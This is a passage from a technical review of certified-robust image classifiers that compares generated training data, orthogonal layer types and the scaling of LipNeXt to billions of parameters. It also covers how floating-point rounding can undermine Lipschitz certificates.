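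They contrast this with ordinary classifiers, which fit hard images easily and learn from them. They cite work by Azizi and co-workers in which adding six times as many generated images as real ones reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy.

Altstidl and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation, in which a network fits its training images too closely and the generated ones stop it from doing so. Two results favour this account:

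- Images from IDDPM added 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 to the 49-million-parameter LiResNet and 6.4 points to the enlarged version. If the images helped mainly by saving capacity, the network with more capacity should have gained less. The comparison is approximate, because the two groups of experiments used different training radii.
- Training only on generated images removes all the hard real ones, yet it lowered certified accuracy from 78.1% to 75.4%. Hu, Leino and colleagues themselves attribute this drop to overfitting.

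Both effects may be present. A network can fail to certify many of its training images and still classify them much better than new ones. Surprisingly, the enlarged LiResNet certified 75.4% on CIFAR-10 when trained on only generated images, but 69.2% when trained on only real ones. Altstidl and colleagues also found that generated images alone were better than real images alone in the two architectures for which they varied the mixture.

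### Seven layer types on the same images

Generated images raised certified accuracy so much that comparisons between designs trained on different data are weak evidence about the designs themselves. Lai and colleagues compared seven types of convolutional layer using the same generated images, loss and surrounding architecture. One was their own Block Reflector Orthogonal (BRO) layer, which reverses the part of each vector that lies along a learned set of directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

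If the columns of a matrix V span those directions, the BRO layer's weight matrix is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

For example, if V is the single column (0.6, 0.8), the layer maps (1, 0) to (0.28, −0.96), which also has length 1. The formula needs no iterative approximation, unlike SOC's series or LOT's inverse square root. V can have half as many columns as the layer has channels, which saves memory. The formula cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, because every W it gives is a reflection that undoes itself when applied twice. For convolutions, BRO works in the frequency domain, as Cayley and LOT layers do.

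The other layers were the linear residual blocks of the original LiResNet, controlled by GloRo's penalty, and five that earlier work had introduced:

| Layer | Backbone layers | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 at 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-10 at 108/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| SLL | 12 | 83 | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 |
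| Cayley | 6 | 68 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| GloRo penalty | 12 | 83 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| SOC | 12 | 83 | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| BRO | 12 | 68 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 |

Generated images raised the BRO network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255 and from 42.5% to 54.5% at 108/255. These gains are much larger than the 1.9-point variation across the seven layers at 36/255.

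The comparison is not fully like for like, because LOT, Cayley and Cholesky layers needed so much memory that Lai and colleagues had to cut the backbone to between 2 and 6 layers. The LOT network still came within 1.9 points of BRO with a sixth as many backbone layers. One reason may be that the backbone is a small part of these networks. Subtracting its weights from the totals leaves about 54 million in the stem, neck, dense layers and head, which all seven versions share.

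With generated images on CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues report 48.4% for the enlarged LiResNet, while Hu, Leino and colleagues report 50.1%. This 1.7-point gap between the two laboratories equals the spread between the seven layers on that dataset.

### Robust overfitting in large networks

Larger networks can need generated images just to keep the certified accuracy they have. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson widened LipNeXt, an architecture of orthogonal layers, at a fixed depth of 32 blocks. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with and without the generated images that Hu, Leino and colleagues had released:

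| Training images | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| Original | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Original and generated | 256 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| Original and generated | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On the original images, the larger network gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.0 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, but lost 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute the loss to robust overfitting, in which a network's fit to the training images keeps improving while its certified accuracy on test images falls. They blame the dataset's small size.

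Generated images helped most at the radii where the larger network had lost certified accuracy. They raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. Doubling its size to 512 million parameters then improved certified accuracy at every radius, although by less than a point at the two larger ones.

These results are consistent with robust overfitting but do not prove it, because the tables give only test accuracy. A larger network could also lose certificates at 108/255 because its training favoured correct classification over wide margins. Certified accuracy on training images would distinguish these explanations, since it should keep rising if the network is overfitting.

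The number of training images can't be the only cause. CIFAR-100 has as many as CIFAR-10, but the same increase in model size raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at every radius without generated images, by 2.8 points at 36/255 and 0.4 points at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains at those radii were 3.0 and 2.8 points. A plausible reason is that 256 million parameters are enough to fit CIFAR-10 closely but not the datasets with more classes.

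Altstidl and colleagues looked for robust overfitting within single training runs and found none. Certified accuracy at the end of training was always within half a point of its highest value. However, their networks were much smaller than LipNeXt, and the only Euclidean radius they measured was 36/255, at which LipNeXt's certified accuracy had not declined either.

### How far can more data go?

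According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the number of training images, at about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, each additional point takes about 15% more images. Starting from 50,000 images, that is about 7,400 more, but after four doublings it is about 119,000 more.

Generated images add far less accuracy than this rate predicts. The filtered CIFAR-10 set that Lai and colleagues used has four million images, more than six doublings of the original 50,000. At this rate, the gain would be over 30 points, four times what they measured. The 8.9 points that Hu, Leino and colleagues gained correspond to fewer than two doublings, or a training set of about 170,000 images. These conversions are rough because the rate may depend on the network and the training method.

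Experiments that varied the number of generated samples gave mixed results, although Brau and colleagues write that certified accuracy rises monotonically with this number. Raising the share of generated images in each batch helped up to a ratio of three generated images to one real image, but removing the real images entirely reduced the gain. In the tables of Altstidl and colleagues, increasing the pool from one million to ten million generated images changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than 0.4 points, and sometimes lowered it. Once the generated images have closed the generalisation gap, more images from the same diffusion model seem to add little. The diffusion model learns only from the original 50,000 images, whereas new photographs could include objects and scenes that those images lack.

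Research on empirical robustness, which is measured with attacks rather than proved by a certificate, suggests that computation could also become a limit. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier by Bartoldson and co-workers that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From the trend across their networks, Bartoldson and co-workers estimate that this accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many. The estimate does not carry over directly to certified networks, which need no attacks during training.

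The benefit of more data also depends on why the remaining images lack certificates. The enlarged LiResNet of Hu, Leino and colleagues certifies 78.1% of CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. It misclassifies 13.0% of the images even without a perturbation, and a standard suite of attacks changes its prediction on another 4.7%. The attacks fail on the last 4.2%, but the model can't certify those images at this radius. At 108/255, the misclassified share is the same, the attacks succeed on another 17.4%, and the last 16.1% resist the attacks but lack certificates. More data can reduce mistakes on unperturbed images, which make up most of the shortfall at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, about a third of the shortfall consists of images that might need only a tighter certificate.

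## Do the gains continue at a billion parameters?

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was still rising at two billion parameters, the size of the largest version of LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, ICLR 2026). The gains came mostly from width. A network with 86 million parameters nearly matched the larger networks after training on generated images.

A billion parameters do not guarantee high certified accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters that certifies 23.2% of Tiny-ImageNet images at 36/255. Their own network, with 64 million parameters, certifies 32.0%.

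LipNeXt is designed to avoid the orthogonalisation formulas, Fourier transforms and spectral-norm estimates that made earlier certified networks slow to train. Its weight matrices are always orthogonal, and it has no convolutions in the usual sense.

### Updating weights on the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt stores an orthogonal matrix X and updates it so that it stays orthogonal. An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient G, which almost always makes the matrix stretch some directions. LipNeXt rotates X instead:

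1. Compute XᵀG and keep only its skew-symmetric part, (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. This discards the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink X.
2. Multiply the result by a small negative number proportional to the learning rate. Call the product A.
3. Replace X with X · exp(A).

As in SOC layers, exp(A) is orthogonal, so X · exp(A) is orthogonal too. LipNeXt applies this idea with Adam, a common optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients.

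SOC layers need about 12 terms of the exponential's series because their skew-symmetric matrix holds all of the layer's weights. In LipNeXt, A holds only one training step. Large networks train with learning rates of around 0.001, so A is usually tiny and a few terms are enough. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson choose the number of terms by the Frobenius norm of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

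| Frobenius norm of A | Formula for exp(A) |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | also A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | also A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full matrix exponential |

They put the overhead at no more than five matrix multiplications per update.

The shortened series is not exactly orthogonal. Multiplying I + A + A²/2 by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so a step with a norm below 0.05 stretches vectors by less than one part in a million. These errors could add up over many thousands of steps, so at the end of every epoch LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It computes the matrix's singular value decomposition, which separates its rotations from its stretch factors, and sets all the stretch factors to 1. This takes a lot of computation, but doing it once per epoch is practical.

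Training also uses Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. For the orthogonal matrices, LipNeXt adds up the matrices A from those steps and applies the exponential of half the sum to the earlier weights. Averaging two orthogonal matrices directly would not work, because the average can shorten vectors, as the averaged skip does.

### Shifting channels instead of convolving

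LipNeXt combines information from different positions in the image by moving values between them. In each block, an orthogonal matrix R first mixes the channels at every position. The block then shifts a different one-sixteenth of the channels by one position in each direction (up, down, left and right) and leaves the other three-quarters in place. Values that leave the grid at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Finally, Rᵀ undoes the mixing. The shift has no weights, and it changes neither the size of the values nor the distance between two inputs.

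Rotating, moving some channels and rotating back together form an orthogonal convolution whose filter covers a position and its four neighbours. The effect is to move the part of each vector that lies along certain directions. BCOP builds its filters from similar pieces, but it must compute and combine projections, whereas LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and a memory copy. As in BCOP, training can change the directions but not how many of them move.

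Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shift with a theorem that a convolution processing each channel separately preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift with a possible change of sign. The theorem is too broad as stated, because on a ring of three positions, a filter with the weights 1/3, −2/3 and −2/3 also preserves all distances. Their proof assumes without justification that all the non-zero weights are equal.

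The theorem holds for filters up to half as wide as the grid, which covers the small filters that networks normally use. To preserve distances, a filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it has more than one non-zero weight, a copy can be shifted so that its first non-zero weight lies on the original's last one. That is the only position where both filters are non-zero, so their dot product isn't zero.

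### A block without an additive skip

The complete LipNeXt block computes

output = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b).

S is the shift, M is a second orthogonal matrix, b is a vector of learned offsets, and p is a learned number for each grid position that lets the network distinguish positions. The activation σ, called β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels (three-quarters by default) and leaves the others unchanged. With β = ½, β-Abs is equivalent to MinMax up to rotations, which the surrounding matrices can supply.

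LipNeXt takes its overall layout from LiResNet, but it isn't a residual network in the strict sense because its block doesn't add its input to its output. Every part of the block preserves the gradient's length, so the block doesn't need a skip connection to keep the gradient from fading. The shift also leaves three-quarters of the rotated channels in place.

How close a block is to the identity at initialization depends on the initial M. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson say the matrices start orthonormal, but the identity and a random rotation are both orthonormal, and they do not say which they used. If M started as the identity, with no offsets, most of the signal would initially pass through with at most a change of sign. A random M would mix all the channels in every block from the start. Starting near the identity helped several earlier designs, so LipNeXt's ability to train 128 blocks without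 a skip connection may depend on this choice.

After the last block, LipNeXt replaces LiResNet's neck with a pooling step that takes the L2 norm of each channel over all positions. This step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and preserves the gradient norm, but it discards information about where in the image a feature appeared.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson tested the parts by changing one at a time in a network with 32 blocks of 2,048 channels on CIFAR-10:

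| Version | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| No shift | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| All channels shifted | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| No position numbers | 84.3 | 72.1 |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping round | 84.6 | 72.6 |
| MinMax instead of β-Abs | 84.4 | 72.7 |
| Absolute value on all channels | 84.3 | 72.5 |
| No correction at the end of each epoch | 84.8 | 72.3 |
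| No Lookahead | 84.4 | 72.4 |

The shift matters most. Shifting every channel also lowers accuracy, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to losing information about original positions. Each of the other changes lowers certified accuracy by at most 1.1 points. A different random seed can change it by almost that much, although all of these changes also lowered it on CIFAR-100.

### Width and depth from 67 million to a billion weights

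Each block has two square matrices, so the stack has 2 × L × W² weights, and multiplying the width by 1.41 adds as many as doubling the depth. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson varied depth and width on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, at radius 1. The table compares networks of equal size. One series keeps 32 blocks and adds channels, and the other keeps 2,048 channels and adds blocks:

| Weights (millions) | 32 blocks: channels | Certified (%) | 2,048 channels: blocks | Certified (%) |
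|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1,024 | 22.9 | 8 | 22.4 |
| 135 | 1,456 | 24.5 | 16 | 24.7 |
| 268 | 2,048 | 26.2 | 32 | 26.2 |
| 537 | 2,896 | 28.2 | 64 | 26.9 |
| 1,074 | 4,096 | 30.0 | 128 | 26.8 |

Each doubling of the weights through extra width raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, and the gains show no sign of shrinking. Extra depth added 2.3 points between 8 and 16 blocks, then 1.5, then 0.7, and then nothing. Starting from a network with 32 blocks of 2,048 channels, quadrupling the weights added 3.8 points when the extra weights went into width and 0.6 points when they went into depth.

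Another table in the paper weakens the second figure. It compares five shapes of network with about a billion weights each:

| Blocks | Channels | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

The network with 128 blocks of 2,048 channels has a certified accuracy of 28.9% here but 26.8% in the depth series. The paper does not explain the difference. With the higher figure, quadrupling the depth adds 2.7 points instead of 0.6, still less than the 3.8 points gained from width. If the two figures come from separate training runs, results can vary between runs by 2.1 points, which is more than the 1.4-point gap between the best and worst of the five shapes. It is therefore uncertain whether 32 blocks is the best depth at this size.

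The clean accuracy of one small network also looks wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list 30.7% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy for 8 blocks of 2,048 channels, which would mean that 73% of the correctly classified images are certified. That share is 56% to 58% for every other network in the grid. The simplest explanation is a misprint in the clean accuracy, since the certified accuracy fits the rest of the series.

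Extra depth may help more when the network is wide. Going from 32 to 64 blocks added 0.7 points at 2,048 channels and 1.4 points at 2,896. But the 64-block network with 2,896 channels appears only in the table of billion-weight networks, and the unexplained difference between the tables makes comparisons across them unreliable.

Part of the early gain from depth may come from information travelling farther. A shift moves a value by one position per block. On a 16 × 16 grid that wraps round, as LiResNet's layout would give, the farthest position is 8 steps across and 8 steps down, so information needs 16 blocks to reach it. In an 8-block network, a position can receive information from only about 56% of the grid before the final pooling. Depth beyond 16 blocks doesn't extend this reach. Limited reach can't be a severe handicap, though, because the 8-block network with 8,192 channels reached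 28.6% certified accuracy.

### An exact bound did not remove the limit on depth

LipNeXt is a good test of the suggestion that LiResNet stopped gaining from depth because the layerwise product bound gets looser with every block. LipNeXt's bound can't loosen this way, because every part of a block preserves the gradient's length, so the stack's true Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 at any depth.

LipNeXt's gains from depth still shrank, and were zero or close to it between 64 and 128 blocks in the depth series. So, as with SOC, looseness in the product bound can't be the only thing limiting the gains from depth. LipNeXt improved over a greater range of depths than LiResNet, so a tighter bound may have helped, but the two sets of results also differ in width, dataset and radius.

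Leino's argument about level curves implies that the certificates can understate the network's robustness even when the bound is exact. Measuring by how much requires attacking the network, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report only clean and certified accuracy.

### Results on all of ImageNet

On the full set of 1,000 classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compared LipNeXt with LiResNet, the enlarged LiResNet of Hu, Leino and colleagues, and BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from their BRO layers. A dash means that the comparison contains no result:

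| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Clean, trained for radius 1 (%) | Certified at radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Enlarged LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
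| LipNeXt, 32 blocks of 4,096 | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 32 blocks of 5,792 | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy on full ImageNet by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. These gains are smaller than the 1.6 to 2.0 points per doubling on the 400-class subset, where all the networks were smaller. Gains on the full dataset may be flattening, or they may always be smaller with 1,000 classes. The paper doesn't report results for smaller LipNeXt networks on full ImageNet, which could settle this.

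Without generated images, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet at radius 36/255. With generated images, BRONet comes within 0.5 points of it with less than a twentieth of its parameters, and slightly beats the one-billion-parameter version. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report a 3% improvement at this radius, but that figure matches only the comparisons that exclude BRONet's best result.

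Lai and colleagues attribute 1.3 points of BRONet's lead over their LiResNet baseline at 36/255 to their logit annealing loss. Replacing a learned downsampling layer with the kind of pooling that LipNeXt uses added 0.5 points, and switching to BRO layers added another 0.5. Training on two million images that they generated with the diffusion model EDM2 added 3.1 points to both BRONet and LiResNet. This gain is larger than that from all three design changes together, and almost as large as the 3.6-point lead of the largest LipNeXt.

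Hu, Hu and Fredrikson did not train LipNeXt on generated ImageNet images, so these results don't show whether the two kinds of gain would add up. On CIFAR-10, generated images helped a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt a great deal. ImageNet has more than a million training images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, so overfitting is probably less of a problem there. But BRONet's 3.1-point gain suggests that extra images still help.

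LipNeXt leads BRONet by more in clean accuracy than in certified accuracy. BRONet with generated images certifies 78% of the images it classifies correctly, while the larger LipNeXt certifies 72%. At a radius of 108/255, BRONet's certified accuracy is 21.6%, but the LipNeXt paper gives no ImageNet figure. LipNeXt could fall behind at that radius if its margins are smaller.

At radius 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy, 8.2 points above LiResNet's 14.2%. This is the largest improvement in the comparison, but LiResNet, a 2023 network with about a fortieth of LipNeXt's parameters, is the only earlier network compared at this radius. BRONet's loss and layers had improved results at every radius up to 108/255, so a BRONet trained for radius 1 would be a stronger baseline.

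Training the larger networks took surprisingly little time. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, an epoch took 5.3 minutes for LiResNet, 10.5 for BRONet, 8.9 for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 17.8 for the two-billion version. The one-billion version was faster than BRONet despite having twelve times as many parameters, because LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that GPUs process quickly. LiResNet needed 32 bits because it occasionally produced numbers too large for bfloat16, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers.

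All these LipNeXt results come from the group that designed the network, with no spread reported over repeated runs. The networks compared also differ in architecture, size and training method. LipNeXt gives good evidence that a certified network can still gain from more parameters at this scale, but weaker evidence of how much.

### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Transformers are the usual choice for very large networks, but attention multiplies pairs of vectors that both depend on the input. The product grows with the square of the input's size, so its slope is unbounded.

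Researchers have tried two ways around this. CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023) uses attention based on Euclidean distance, with 6 layers for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a transformer built on shifts and trains it with a Lipschitz penalty similar to LiResNet's. Its experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and additional generated images improved its results overall. CertViT is the only other transformer in its comparison. LipNeXt goes further in this direction, using neither attention nor a feed-forward layer with a skip connection. It draws on research showing that simple operations can replace attention in a transformer's layout.

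### How the results relate to randomized smoothing

Radius 1 is the convention in randomized smoothing, but the ImageNet comparison by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson includes only Lipschitz-based networks. The 22.4% therefore shows progress over LiResNet but not how LipNeXt compares with smoothing, which researchers have studied extensively on ImageNet. Newer smoothing methods improved on earlier smoothing results by first using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy of the image.

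LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and need only one forward pass each, so even a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt should need much less computation per image than a smoothed network of ordinary size.

The computation that smoothing requires also limits how precisely researchers can measure its certified accuracy. If a method certifies 22% of a 500-image sample, the size that Hu, Zou and colleagues describe as typical, the standard error from the choice of images is about 1.9 percentage points. With all 50,000 images, it is 0.2 points. Small differences between smoothing and Lipschitz results may therefore be due to chance.

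### Rounding errors and low precision

The certificates are proved for networks that calculate with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Rounding can make the outputs for two extremely close inputs differ by a fixed amount, so the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense.

The bound usually overstates how fast the margin falls, which gives certified networks some slack that might absorb the rounding. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on three small, fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. He used a formally verified certifier that computes its bounds in exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself.

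Murray found false certificates by searching near the boundary between two classes for pairs of inputs where the certifier guaranteed one prediction and the network gave another. Their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 at 32-bit precision, and between 0.0004 and 0.009 at 16-bit precision. The largest is about 6% of the usual radius of 36/255.

He then searched for failures that would matter to a user, using real test images and ordinary radii. He found none for the normally trained networks at 32-bit precision. Their rounding errors were far smaller than the slack in most certificates.

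An attacker who controls the weights can change this. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract the effect. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, so the certificates stay the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same trick refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

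His remedy is to subtract a bound on the rounding error from the margin before checking the certificate:

margin − (Lipschitz bound × radius) − (rounding error at the image + rounding error within the radius) > 0.

Accounting for rounding error in the certificate requires a limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. Including this limit reduced certified accuracy by 3.6 points or less on five of the six networks in the main comparison. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.0%. Measuring part of the error with a 64-bit run of the same network recovered 10.6 of the 19 lost points.

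Network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 loss, since another network with the same architecture lost less than a point on handwritten characters. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, so the loss depends on the ratio of that norm to the certified radius, which was 207 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on the characters. A 224 × 224 ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so its norm is about 7 times as large if the values are of similar size. The ratio would then be roughly 1,450 at radius 36/255 and about 200 at radius 1. A worst-case rounding bound could therefore remove many ImageNet certificates at the smaller radius, even at 32-bit precision.

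Murray's method certified nothing on any of his networks at 16-bit precision. Its bounds become useless once a layer's number of inputs times the format's relative rounding error reaches 1. The relative rounding error of bfloat16 is up to 1/256, eight times that of the 16-bit format he tested, so the limit would be 256 inputs. LipNeXt's widest layers have 5,792. At 32-bit precision, the product for those layers would be only about 0.0003.

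This does not show that LipNeXt's certificates are false. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report training in bfloat16 but don't state a precision for certification, and they could run the finished network at 32 bits. Murray's method also assumes the worst case for every rounding error, but real errors partly cancel. His theory does not yet cover adding up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, which GPUs often do.

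LipNeXt should be easier to check rigorously than most large certified networks. Murray's theory covers matrix multiplications, offsets and activations that need no rounding, and taking an absolute value or moving a channel needs none. He expects residual connections to need an extra error term because their additions round. LipNeXt has no residual connections, but its position numbers and final pooling would need similar treatment. Extending the theory to those steps and running the network at 32 bits would show how many of the ImageNet certificates hold when a computer executes the network.
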